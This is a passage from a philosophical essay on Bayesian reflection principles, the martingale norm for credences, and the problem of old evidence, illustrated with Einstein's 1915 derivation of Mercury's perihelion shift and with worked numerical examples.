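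In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) proposes a mirror-image rule for such losses. When an agent judges that a change has left her worse placed, her later credence in A, supposing her earlier credence was r, should be r. If the student finds a note that she had once reached 0.54, she should return to 0.54. Spohn argues that every change is either favourable or unfavourable, so one of the two principles always applies. The overreactor is a problem for this view. Her thinking warrants moving only from 0.5 to 0.6, but she ends at 0.9, so afterwards she should trust neither her old credence nor her new one. One could split her change into learning followed by exaggeration, but Spohn does not explain how to apply the rule to several changes in a row.

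In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks escort a traveller to Shangri-La. The route depends on a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she goes through the mountains and keeps her memories of the trip. If it lands tails, she goes by sea, and the monks replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. On the mountain path she is certain where she is. She also knows that when she arrives, her credence in having come that way will drop to 0.5, even though she will have forgotten nothing, because she would have the same memories either way. Someone checking a proof is in this position if she knows that she would later seem to remember checking a step even if she had skipped it. The student who really did test 3 would then end up between 0.36 and 0.54.

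Maher's magician, Persi, does not know how a coin will land but is so eloquent that anyone who talks to him becomes certain of whatever he tells them. In Briggs's version, the listener is 90 per cent confident that Persi knows the outcome. Reflection requires her to be certain of heads on the supposition that he will convince her of it, which is too much trust. A person's own arguments can persuade her in the same way, since a proof with a subtle error may feel as conclusive as a sound one.

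Luc Bovens's example is a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her credence now, provided she expects to get true evidence that does not mislead her and to judge it well. This seems wrong, because expecting contrary evidence is different from having it, but the record of other small-town scientists is evidence she already has. The case for Briggs's verdict is stronger when the scientist has only thinking to do. For example, a mathematician who has finished a proof of a famous conjecture may know that most such proofs collapse when their authors reread them. The predictable fall in her credence shows a fault in her present credence. If her proof contains an error, the error is already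 on the page, so she cannot excuse her confidence by saying that the contrary evidence has not arrived.

Briggs's own example is about standards. An agnostic is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief (roughly, they think a person may choose to believe). She expects that studying there would give her a credence of 0.90 in God's existence. She can disregard this prediction if she thinks the place would corrupt her judgement, but she should obey reflection if she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she now misses. Standards can also drift during deliberation. After many hours on a conjecture, a mathematician who would once have demanded a proof may begin to accept "it holds in every case I have tried". This may be a lapse, or she may have realised that her old demand was unreasonable, and the two can feel alike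 to her. Briggs's account does not cover an education that gives the student good reason to question conditionalization itself. Someone thinking about the foundations of probability could well find such a reason, so this exclusion is more serious for deliberation than for university courses.

### Qualified Reflection

To accommodate these cases, Briggs attaches two conditions to the principle. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent should obey reflection provided that, for each proposition B that might be the whole of what she learns:

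(i) she is certain that her later credence in A given B will equal her present credence in A given B; and

(ii) she is certain that if she later has credence 1 in B, then B is true.

In effect, the agent is certain that she will conditionalize, at least where A is concerned (condition (i)), and that she will not mistake her evidence (condition (ii)). Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her present credences and is sure conditionalization is the right way to update, and that the possible Bs form a partition.

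The proof is that, given the two conditions, the agent ends with credence r in A only if she learns some B for which her present credence in A given B is r. If she ends at r, one of those Bs is true, so her present credence in A conditional on ending at r is an average of numbers that all equal r, and is therefore r.

A person who expects to take LSQ violates (i) if it will inflate her confidence beyond what her evidence supports, and (ii) if it will make her believe falsehoods that would justify the confidence. Reasoning can go wrong in the same two ways. Someone might give a sound consideration too much weight, which (i) excludes, or make an arithmetic error and then reason perfectly from the wrong figure, which (ii) excludes.

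Taken literally, these conditions mean that Qualified Reflection hardly applies to pure deliberation, in which the agent observes nothing. With nothing to learn, the partition has only one member, a tautology, so the principle covers only agents who meet (i) by being certain that deliberation will not change their credence in A.

One alternative is to treat the results of thinking as things the agent learns. For the student, B might be "7 divides 1,001". But then (ii) requires her to be certain that she will not make a mistake in the division, and few people should be certain of that. Spohn instead limits the reflection principles to empirical matters, because he holds that the formal sciences need different methods.

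It works better to let B describe what happened in her thinking: "I divided 1,001 by 7 and found no remainder." She is unlikely to be wrong about that, so (ii) nearly holds, and she can allow for her mistakes when she decides what the result shows. Suppose one in fifty of her divisions gives the wrong verdict, whichever verdict is right. Before dividing, she gives 7 one chance in seven of being a factor. If she finds no remainder, there is an 11 per cent chance that she has slipped, so her credence that 1,001 is prime should fall to 0.07 and not to 0. If she finds a remainder, it should rise to 0.631, slightly less than the 0.633 that perfect arithmetic would justify. She has about a 16 per cent chance of finding no remainder, so her expected later credence is

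0.157 × 0.069 + 0.843 × 0.631 = 0.54,

which is her present credence. A fallible reasoner can therefore satisfy the martingale norm and reflection as long as she makes the right allowance for her own errors. She still has to be able to list the possible results before she starts.

Even a careful reasoner may violate (i) by ignoring a search that finds nothing. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe an agent who will become certain that a coin landed heads if it did, but will stay at 0.5 if it landed tails. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The student would make the same mistake if she dropped to 0 on finding that 7 is a factor but stayed at 0.54 on finding that it isn't. Her expected later credence, ignoring slips, would be 6/7 × 0.54, or about 0.46. To avoid this, she has to raise her credence a little each time a search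 for a factor fails.

Zollman and Dorst distinguish two reasons why the agent with the coin might stay at 0.5. She might change her mind about the set-up. She was certain that she would not miss a heads, but when no news comes, she decides that she might have. A bookmaker can always exploit an agent who does this. Alternatively, she might keep her view of the set-up but be unsure what her own credence is, so she cannot reason from "I am still uncertain" to "it must have landed tails". It is harder to show that this second agent is incoherent. If she reliably acts on her credences, she learns them from her choices, and she either corrects herself or becomes open to some kinds of Dutch book. If she does not reliably act on them, her violation may last, and Zollman and Dorst leave open whether it is irrational.

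### Distorted Reflection and the size of the correction

Hardly anyone is certain that she will respond perfectly to her evidence, and Qualified Reflection places no constraint on an agent with the slightest doubt. Briggs therefore adds a principle that makes an allowance for expected error. According to Distorted Reflection,

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r,

where D_r is the amount by which the agent expects r to be too high, compared with the credence that conditionalizing on true evidence would have given her. To calculate it, she considers each combination W of something she might learn with the fact that she ends at r, and takes a weighted average of the errors:

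D_r = Σ [r − Cr₀(A | W)] × Cr₀(W) / Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r).

If she expects r to be too low, D_r is negative.

In the Persi case, A is the proposition that the coin landed heads. The listener has credence 0.5 that he will report heads and thereby bring her to credence 1. On the supposition that he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he is guessing and happens to be right, and a 5 per cent chance that he is guessing and wrong. Her present credence in heads given his report is therefore 0.95, and

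D₁ = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.05.

On the supposition that she will be certain of heads, she should now have credence 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Briggs then supposes that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but that the listener will believe him anyway. There is a 0.05 chance that he reports heads quickly, which would make her certainty too high by 0.5, and a 0.45 chance that he reports heads slowly, which would justify her certainty. The correction is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.05, as before. A small error she is sure to make therefore requires the same correction as a large error she will probably avoid. In Maher's original story, where Persi knows nothing, D₁ is 0.5 and she should ignore him.

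The same numbers apply to thinking. Suppose a mathematician becomes certain of a theorem whenever she finds what looks like a proof. Nine in ten of her apparent proofs are sound, and when one is unsound, the theorem is equally likely to be true or false. Her credence in the theorem today, given that she will find an apparent proof tomorrow, should be 0.95. The variant in which Persi talks quickly corresponds to knowing which proofs she will have checked twice.

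Persi also violates reflection without violating the martingale norm. He is as likely to report tails as heads, and if he reports tails, her credence in heads will be too low by 0.05. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5, the same as her present one. In general, weighting each D_r by the chance of ending at r gives

Σ Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r) × D_r = (expected later credence) − (present credence).

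Reflection requires every correction to be zero, whereas the martingale norm requires only that the corrections average zero. The LSQ and forgotten spaghetti cases violate both norms because the agent knows in which direction she will go wrong.

This distinction bears on a defence of reflection that Briggs discusses, in which Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe an agent called Rational Joe. Joe sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how strongly his evidence supports a claim. He corrects any error he notices and expects the rest to cancel out, so he can obey reflection without believing himself infallible. But to obey it, his errors must balance among the occasions on which he reaches the same credence. For example, half the times he ends at 0.7, his evidence might support 0.6, and the other half 0.8. The overreactor's errors balance overall, since she is as likely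 to end 0.3 too high as 0.3 too low, but they don't balance at each credence, so she satisfies only the martingale norm.

Briggs calls this kind of balance a lucky coincidence, which reflects Joe's ignorance of how he will go wrong more than any trust in his own judgement. Many people know something about how they go wrong. For example, someone who has learned that she usually becomes too confident has a positive D_r for high values of r, so she would be unwise to imitate Joe.

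Distorted Reflection is a theorem of the probability calculus. The definition of D_r reduces to r − Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r), so the principle only equates a quantity with itself. No coherent agent can violate it, so it cannot serve as a further norm. A person who regards LSQ as a source of insight sets D_r to zero, and the principle gives no grounds for calling her mistaken.

Briggs compares the usefulness of Distorted Reflection to that of Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the axioms and lets people calculate a difficult probability from easier ones. In a second version of the LSQ story, God might descend from the clouds to announce that a person can fly, which would justify her believing it. Suppose she gives this one chance in 10,000, gives taking the drug one chance in 100, and otherwise has credence 0.001 that she can fly. On the supposition that she will be 0.99 confident tomorrow,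 the drug is about a hundred times as likely an explanation as the announcement. D_r, the amount to subtract from 0.99, is then 0.979, so on that supposition her credence should rise only to 0.011.

Such a calculation helps because she can judge the likelihood of the drug and of the announcement separately. In pure deliberation, she may be able to say only that she will end with credence r. Then there is just one W, and calculating D_r requires the conditional credence she was trying to find. She can still estimate D_r from her record. If 38 of the last 40 theorems she felt certain of turned out to be true, D₁ is about 0.05. For a language model, measurements of how its credences drift during reasoning could supply part of such a record. This evidence comes from observing past deliberation, so an agent who thinks only about the present question must already have it.

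### When the agent is unsure what her evidence supports

A person usually does not know what her evidence supports before she thinks a question through, and this creates a different difficulty. Let P(A) be the credence in A that her evidence makes rational, whether or not she has it. An obvious counterpart of reflection requires her credence in A, on the supposition that P(A) = t, to be t. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, applies a theorem of Dov Samet's to this rule. The theorem implies that the rule holds in a finite model only if the agent must be certain either of what her evidence supports or of an obvious falsehood. The rule therefore excludes the uncertainty that gives people a reason to deliberate.

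Dorst explains the failure with three engineers who share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Hiedi is sure that the controls handle smoothly and has credence 0.9 that the plane is safe. Lois is sure they do not and has credence 0.5. Mil suspects they do not, but she respects Hiedi's expertise and settles on 0.7. Mil's credence is the rational one, though she is unsure of this. If she learned that the evidence supports exactly 0.7, under the rule she would stay at 0.7. But she would also learn that Hiedi was wrong, and because Hiedi's opinion was her reason for going as high as 0.7, she should drop to 0.6. So further thought can confirm that a person's credence was right and, by doing so, give her good reason to change it.

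Adam Elga's repair, New Rational Reflection, takes account of this extra information. Where π is a possible rational credence function, that is, a complete assignment of credences to propositions,

Cr(A | P = π) = π(A | P = π).

On the supposition that π is rational, the agent's credence in A should equal the credence π gives A conditional on π being rational. For Mil, this gives the correct answer of 0.6.

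Dorst accepts Elga's principle as true but thinks it too weak, because it permits evidence that is certain to mislead. For example, an unmarked clock might have a single hand that points at random to one of twelve positions. After a glance, a person can tell where it points only to within one position either way. If it points to 2, her evidence supports credence 1/3 in each of 1, 2 and 3, and so credence 2/3 that the position is odd, although 2 is even. The positions on either side of the hand always have the opposite parity to the hand's own position, so her evidence always favours the wrong answer about whether that position is odd or even. She cannot exploit this, because she would have to know where the hand is to work out what her evidence supports.

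On this description of the clock, her credence that the position is odd is 0.5 before the glance and either 2/3 or 1/3 afterwards, with equal probability. Her expected later credence is 0.5, as the martingale norm requires, yet her squared error is certain to rise from 0.25 to 0.44. She can therefore satisfy the norm while knowing in advance that the change will make her credence less accurate.

To exclude such cases, Dorst proposes a principle called Trust. In its simplest form, an agent's credence in A, on the supposition that her evidence supports A to degree t or more, should be at least t. The clock case violates Trust because, on the supposition that the evidence supports "odd" to degree 2/3 or more, the position is certain to be even, so the credence in "odd" is 0. Mil can satisfy Trust if, for example, she thinks the evidence is equally likely to support 0.7 and 0.9, and her credence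 in the plane's safety would be 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. On the supposition that the evidence supports at least 0.7, her credence is then 0.75. Trust lets her credence differ from the exact degree of support while she still treats strong support as a sign of truth.

The full principle also has to hold when the agent and the evidence both take some further proposition q for granted:

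Cr(A | q and P(A | q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Without this addition, new information could make her stop trusting her evidence. Dorst shows that Trust captures what I. J. Good meant by the value of evidence. An agent whose evidence satisfies Trust can expect following it to make her credences more accurate and her decisions better.

Both repairs concern what the evidence supports, and neither guarantees that the agent will work this out by thinking. Someone may trust her evidence fully and still expect to misread it, in which case she also needs a correction like D_r. Mathematics raises a further problem. If a student's evidence includes the axioms of arithmetic, it arguably supports every claim they settle to degree 0 or 1, and it supports "1,001 is prime" to degree 0. She should be certain that the claim is true on the supposition that her evidence supports it to degree 1, and certain that it is false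 on the supposition that her evidence supports it to degree 0. Neither requirement helps her choose a credence such as 0.54 before she knows which supposition is correct. The repairs help more with questions like the safety of a plane, where the evidence may support an intermediate credence.

### Stopping when confident and choosing with hindsight

So far "later" has meant a time fixed in advance. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, points out that the successive credences of an agent who conditionalizes form a martingale, so her expected credence at any fixed later time equals her present credence. But people rarely think for a fixed period and usually stop when they feel sure enough. This looks like cheating, since a person could keep thinking until the answer she likes seems probable and then stop.

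A small example shows why this does not work. Suppose a thinker has credence 0.5 in A and can take two steps of reasoning. Each step is equally likely to raise or lower her credence by 0.25, and she responds to each one correctly. She decides to stop as soon as she reaches 0.75. The four equally likely courses of reasoning are:

| Credence after step 1 | Credence after step 2, if she takes it | Credence when she stops | Highest credence over both steps |
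|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Under her stopping rule, she is twice as likely to finish above 0.5 as below it, but her expected credence is 0.5 because the falls, though less likely, are larger. Reflection also holds. Her present credence in A, given that she stops at 0.75, is 0.75.

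Being willing to think for longer does not let her guarantee a higher credence. Say she starts at 0.5, stops if she reaches 0.9, and has a chance c of ever getting there. Her expected final credence is then at least 0.9 × c. If she expects to reason properly, that expectation is 0.5, so c cannot exceed 5/9. An agent who starts at 0.5 and is sure she can think her way to 0.9 therefore does not expect to reason properly, much like someone about to take LSQ.

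Unlike the other columns, the last column of the table gives her credence at the moment she was most confident, which she picks out after taking both steps. Her expected credence at that moment is 0.69, although she made no error at any step. Reflection fails too, because if her highest credence is 0.75, it must have gone up and then down, so her credence in A given that information should be 0.5 rather than 0.75.

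Probability theorists call a moment a stopping time if the agent can always tell, from what she knows by then, whether it has arrived. "The first time I reach 0.75" is a stopping time, but "the time at which I am most confident" is not, because whether it has arrived depends on what happens next. In *Stopping to Reflect*, a reply to Arntzenius, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) show that reflection can fail for moments that are not stopping times, even if the agent never loses information and always conditionalizes. The failure arises because, when the moment comes, her credence that it has come is strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, when she reaches 0.75 after one step, she gives only an even chance to this being her peak.

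Alan Hájek's cable guy paradox shows that an unspecified "some time later" can mislead. A cable engineer will arrive at a random moment between 8 am and 4 pm, and the customer has credence 0.5 that he will come by noon. She is certain that her credence will soon be lower, because some time must pass after 8 am before he arrives, and each minute without him makes a morning visit less likely. *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* (Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff, 2008) shows that she should still not lower it now. There is a one in four chance that he will have come by 10 am, which would make her credence 1, and a three in four chance that he won't have, which would make it 1/3. The average is 0.5, as it is for every other fixed time. A person waiting for an idea may be in the same position. If she thinks that a conjecture, if true, has a proof she could find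 within the hour, her credence in it will fall while nothing occurs to her, but she need not lower it in advance.

Kierland and colleagues propose that an agent's present credence in A should be r on the supposition that her credence in A will be r at some future time, even if she does not know when. The two-step example fits this principle. On the supposition that she will be at 0.75 at some point, her credence in A should be 0.75, because she can recognise when she first reaches 0.75. But it should be 0.5 on the supposition that 0.75 will be her peak. An investigator who quotes the most confident step of a finished chain of thought has chosen such a peak, and should expect that step to overstate the case for its conclusion even if the reasoning was faultless.

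## Old evidence and the discovery of what a theory entails

In November 1915 Albert Einstein became more confident in general relativity without observing anything new. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, shifts slightly with each revolution. Urbain Le Verrier had recognised in 1859 that Newton's physics could not explain all of the shift. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). On 18 November, Einstein published a calculation that derived this figure from his new theory (Weinstein 2022).

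The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that conditionalization cannot represent this change of mind. Let H be general relativity and E the anomaly in Mercury's motion. Einstein was already certain of E, so Cr(E) = 1, and therefore Cr(E | H) = 1 as well. By Bayes's theorem,

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H) × Cr(E | H) / Cr(E) = Cr(H).

So it seems that old evidence can never raise anyone's credence in a new theory. Allowing for slight doubt about E makes little difference. If H entails E, and an agent has credence 0.3 in H and 0.99 in E, becoming certain of E raises her credence in H only to 0.303. Yet scientists often argue from old evidence. In Glymour's other examples, Copernicus relied on observations made over millennia, and Newton relied on Kepler's laws.

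### Evidential support and the change in 1915

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes two problems of old evidence. The first concerns support, since physicists today still count Mercury's motion as good evidence for general relativity even though it no longer makes them more confident in the theory. The second concerns what raised Einstein's credence in the theory in 1915.

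A natural answer is that E supports H if learning E would have raised the agent's credence in H, had she not already known E. Colin Howson developed this answer in the 1980s. It is hard to say, though, what her credences would have been if she had not known E. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, reports Charles Chihara's objection that one cannot simply delete E from what she knows, because she would still be certain of "E or it is raining" and "E or it is not raining", which together imply E. Ellery Eells added that without E she might never have thought of H, or might even be dead, if knowing E once saved her life.

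Garber points out that even a successful account of support would not explain why Einstein's credence rose in 1915. That rise is the part of the problem that matters for the martingale norm, because it came from pure deliberation.

### Garber's solution

Garber begins with a case in which Glymour's conclusion is correct. If a theorist builds H to account for E, and knows from the start that it does, this doesn't raise her credence in H, because her initial credence already reflects it. The puzzle arises only if she discovers the connection later. A logically omniscient agent never makes such a discovery, so Garber attributes the puzzle to the assumption of logical omniscience. On his account, Einstein's credence rose because he learned the proposition "H entails E" (X for short).

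I. J. Good had already suggested that an agent who learns X could set Cr(E | H) to 1 and then adjust her other credences until they are coherent again. This changes nothing when E is old evidence, since Cr(E | H) is already 1. Garber proposes instead that she conditionalize on X, moving from Cr(H) to Cr(H | X).

This requires her to be uncertain of X beforehand, although X is a logical truth if it is true at all. Garber makes room for the uncertainty by narrowing what the model describes. Many Bayesians imagine a scientific robot whose language can express everything in science. Garber prefers to think of a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the propositions that her problem involves. The calculator treats H, E and X as unanalysed units, each of which may be true or false, so there are eight possible combinations. A bet against X wins in some of them, and coherence therefore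 allows any credence in X. To make X behave like entailment, Garber adds the constraint

Cr(E | H & X) = 1,

which excludes the combination in which H and X are true but E is false.

When E is certain, four combinations remain. Garber gives them these credences:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

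If the theorist discovers that H entails E (call this X), her credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proves that, apart from a few special cases, for any intermediate credences in H and X there are infinitely many coherent ways to fill in the table so that E is certain and learning X raises the credence in H.

This existence proof shows only that the discovery can raise a coherent agent's credence in H. Suppose the four entries were 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row, and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row. The credences in H and X would still be 0.4, and the agent would still satisfy Garber's constraint, but discovering that H entails E would lower her credence in H to 0.25. The proof doesn't show that this table is less reasonable than the other. Garber also leaves it to historians to check whether Einstein was uncertain of X beforehand and whether the derivation changed his mind.

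### Conditions for a rise

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, which appeared in the same volume as Garber's paper, prefers to call the problem one of "new explanation of common knowledge". Jeffrey supplied conditions under which learning X must raise the credence in H. Let Y be the proposition that H entails not-E. The condition that does most of the work is

Cr(H | X or Y) ≥ Cr(H).

Learning that a theory H makes some definite prediction about E, without learning which, should not lower one's credence in H. Let X be the claim that H entails E, and Y the claim that H entails not-E. Since E is certain, Y would refute H. So if learning "X or Y" is not to lower the theorist's credence in H, learning X must raise it enough to compensate for the risk of Y.

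John Earman noticed that if X and Y are equally likely, X must at least double the credence in H, so the condition cannot hold for any theory with a credence above 0.5. Sprenger also objects to Jeffrey's motivation. Newton took up his theory of gravitation partly because he could see that it would have consequences for the tides, before he knew what they were. But that is a reason to work on a theory, not to raise one's credence in it, since a theory that makes more predictions has more ways to be false.

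Earman considered two replacements. One requires X to support H more than the discovery that H makes no prediction about E would, which Sprenger thinks comes close to assuming the conclusion. The other requires the theorist to be certain in advance that H predicts either E or not-E. Earman conceded that Einstein lacked this certainty, since even his published paper did not prove that his solution of the equations was the only one. Still, Einstein had reason to expect some definite figure, because in 1913 he and Michele Besso had tried to calculate Mercury's motion from an earlier version of his equations, and according to Weinstein they got 1,821 arcseconds.

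Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced entailment with explanation in 2015. They let X be "H adequately explains E" and Y be "H's best competitor adequately explains E". They assume H is more credible if it alone explains E than if neither theory does or only the competitor does. They also assume H is more credible if both theories explain E than if only the competitor does, and at least as credible as if neither does. These assumptions imply that learning X raises credence in H.

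Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, show that these conditions allow H to lose credence when the theorist learns that H explains E and its competitor does not. For example, she might have credence 0.8 in H if both theories explain E, 0.5 if only H does, 0.3 if neither does and 0.1 if only the competitor does. If she is 70 per cent confident that both explain E and gives each of the other three cases 10 per cent, her credence in H is 0.65. Learning that only H explains E would then lower it to 0.5. Eva and Hartmann rule this out by requiring H to be equally credible when both theories explain E and when neither does.

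Eva and Hartmann prefer a simpler account, however, that uses a single proposition A, "H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E". Le Verrier had suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury, and Hugo von Seeliger had suggested a ring of matter around the sun, but by 1915 neither was a serious competitor. If there had been a good rival explanation, Einstein's derivation would have impressed physicists less. Eva and Hartmann assume only that H is more credible if A is true than if it is false. The theorist updates by Jeffrey's rule, so she need not become certain of A. Suppose her credence in H is 0.7 given A and 0.2 otherwise. If the derivation raises her credence in A from 0.2 to 0.8, her credence in H rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether scientists have credences in propositions like A and revise them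 in this way.

Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's solution for deductive cases but doubts that it extends to explanations that only make the evidence probable. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer, wonder whether she smokes, and work out from data they already have that smoking explains lung cancer. Kinney argues that this should not make them more confident that she smokes, since the frequencies of cancer among smokers and non-smokers already determine how confident they should be. But this assumes that the doctors have worked out what the frequencies imply about her. A doctor who had the records but had never compared the two groups could still change her mind by comparing them, which would be logical learning of the kind Garber describes.

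### Sprenger's counterfactual credences

Sprenger combines Garber's proposition X with Howson's suppositions about what an agent would believe without E. The model describes the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but does not know all the observations. Her credences meet three conditions. Supposing that H is true and entails E, she is certain of E. Supposing that H is false, her credence in E is the same whether or not H entails E. To motivate this condition, Sprenger imagines that Steven had to cancel a ski trip. If he then mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket for it, we learn nothing about whether he will buy one now. Supposing that H is true but does not entail E, her credence in E is below a certain threshold, which is 1 when H and X are independent. Given these conditions, H is more credible on E and X together than on E alone.

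The size of the increase depends on how surprising X is. Suppose the imagined scientist has credence 0.3 in H and considers X independent of H, and that E has a 10 per cent chance unless H is true and entails it. Conditional on E, adding X raises her credence in H from 0.66 to 0.81 if she gives X credence 0.4, and from 0.38 to 0.81 if she gives X only 0.05. If someone designed H to fit E, so that X is certain given E, adding X makes no difference, which agrees with Garber's view of theories made to order.

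Eva and Hartmann object to the third condition because a person can be confident of E for reasons unrelated to H. For example, someone sitting at a desk may be almost certain that it is sunny outside, though sitting there neither entails nor explains the sunshine.

Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, raises a more basic difficulty. Einstein knew about Mercury when he had his insight, so a model of a scientist who doesn't know about it is "an elegant solution to the wrong problem". Supposing that the imagined scientist is nearly certain of E doesn't help either. Pregel calculates that if her credence in E is 0.99, X can add only about 0.01 to her credence in H, but the derivation gave general relativity strong support. Pregel's objection is decisive for the question about 1915. The martingale norm also concerns an agent's actual credences,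 not hypothetical ones.

### Did the derivation confirm the theory?

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach. Garber's model lets an agent be certain of one logical truth and unsure of another with the same form, only because it treats the second as an unanalysed unit. Howson calls this selective blindness. He also finds it bizarre that arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity, since "H entails E" is in effect an arithmetical statement once sentences and proofs are coded as numbers. His main objection is that physicists from Einstein onwards have held that Mercury's motion itself confirmed general relativity. The derivation may have raised their confidence, but that doesn't make it evidence, since a drug could raise their confidence too.

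Howson's own solution treats probability as a relation between propositions, rather than as someone's state of mind at a particular date, so it doesn't matter that physicists already knew E. Observers had measured the unexplained shift as 45 arcseconds, give or take 5, and general relativity predicted 43. E was therefore practically certain if general relativity was true, but extremely improbable on the older theory. If its probability on the older theory was 1 in 10,000, for example, E would turn odds of 100 to 1 against general relativity into odds of 100 to 1 in favour.

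This answers the question of support well and is compatible with Garber's answer to the question about 1915. The arithmetic raised Einstein's credence in general relativity only because he already had the observations, which could not raise it until he had done the arithmetic. Howson replies to the worry about logical omniscience that the probability axioms are no more demanding than deductive logic, which people cannot follow perfectly either. That is a reasonable defence of the axioms as a standard for finished arguments. But a physicist halfway through the calculation also needs a credence, and "selective blindness" describes her position accurately because she cannot yet use a likelihood that depends on the result.

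### What a failed search should do

In Garber's table, a theorist who learned that H does not entail E would have to lower her credence in H to 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. Her expected credence after learning whether H entails E equals her starting credence of 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.17 ≈ 0.4.

In practice she is more likely to try for a while and find nothing. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.3 in H and allows herself a month to derive E from it. She thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and success would raise her credence to 0.6. If c is her credence after a failed search, the martingale norm requires

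0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × c = 0.3,

so c = 0.18/0.8 = 0.225. If she planned to stay at 0.3 after failing, her expected later credence would be 0.36. She would then be open to the same Dutch book as anyone else who violates the norm, and would lose 6 cents for every dollar ticket on H.

Failing to find a derivation is weaker evidence than learning that none exists. Suppose the physicist has credence 0.4 that H entails E, and an even chance of finding the derivation if there is one. Her credence in H is 0.6 if H entails E and 0.1 if it doesn't. A proof that no derivation exists would lower her credence in H to 0.1. A failed search lowers her credence in the entailment only from 0.4 to 0.25. Her credence in H is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225, down from 0.3.

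Eva and Hartmann's model gives the same figure if the norm also applies to A. In the example above, success raised the credence in A from 0.2 to 0.8. If success has a 20 per cent chance, failure must lower the credence in A to 0.05, and Jeffrey's rule then gives H a credence of 0.225.

A failed search is weak evidence against the theory if the physicist had little chance of succeeding, so the calculation already allows for the possibility that she was just not clever enough. If her chance of success is q, failure lowers her credence by q/(1 − q) times the amount that success would have raised it. At a 20 per cent chance, the fall is a quarter of the rise. A beginner with a 2 per cent chance of success would drop only from 0.3 to 0.294. Reasoners should therefore treat a failed search as evidence, however weak, whenever success was possible and would have raised their credence.

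The estimate of q should come before the search, because after a failed search it is tempting to decide that the derivation was always going to be too hard and leave one's credence unchanged. The lack of a derivation counts as a failed search only if someone has looked for one. Pregel notes that eighteen centuries passed between Aristarchus's proposal that the earth circles the sun and Copernicus's demonstration that this could explain the apparent backward motion of the planets. During that time, a thinker had reason to count the missing explanation against the idea only to the extent that capable people had tried to find it.

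It also matters what else the search might have turned up. The physicist might discover that H entails not-E, which would take her credence to 0. If she gives this a 20 per cent chance too, there is a 60 per cent chance that she finds nothing either way, and her credence should then be

(0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0) / 0.6 = 0.3.

So an inconclusive month should leave her credence unchanged. If the chance of a refutation were 30 per cent, an inconclusive month would raise it to 0.36, because H would have survived a serious risk of refutation. Her credence should still be 0.225 if she learns only that she did not derive E, since she might have refuted H. She therefore has to distinguish "I found no derivation" from "I found nothing either way" before she decides how much to change her credence.

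Under Jeffrey's disputed condition, learning that H makes some definite prediction about E should not lower one's credence in H. It follows that learning that H makes no such prediction should not raise it. The example shows why this cannot be a general rule. A theorist who thought a refutation more likely than a success may become more confident in the theory on learning that it makes no prediction about E.

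### When the theory itself is new

All of these calculations start from a credence in H, so, like reflection, they do not apply until someone has thought of H. If a theorist finds H by looking for something that would entail E, she knows the entailment as soon as she has the theory. Garber's model then has no further discovery to represent, and her first credence in H has to take the old evidence into account.

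In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn propose that agents include a catch-all hypothesis that the truth lies outside the theories they have considered. When someone thinks of a new theory, it splits off from the catch-all, leaving a smaller one. Wenmackers and Romeijn use sets of probability assignments for the catch-all, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. A physicist with credence 0.9 in the old theory and 0.1 in the catch-all might give a new theory 0.04 and keep 0.06 for theories still unknown. These two credences must sum to 0.1, but that does not determine how much the new theory should get.

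The martingale norm can still apply to propositions she could already state, such as the old theory. Suppose her credence in the old theory is 0.9, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a year's thought will produce a rival that explains E, which would lower that credence to 0.3. If the year passes without such a rival, her credence should rise to (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.3)/0.9 ≈ 0.967. Eva and Hartmann connect their account to this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call the no-alternatives argument. According to this argument, if scientists search hard for alternatives to a theory and find none, their failure is some evidence that the theory is true. As with the derivation, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed, which is especially hard to estimate for ideas nobody has had.

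## Logical learning as ruling out possibilities

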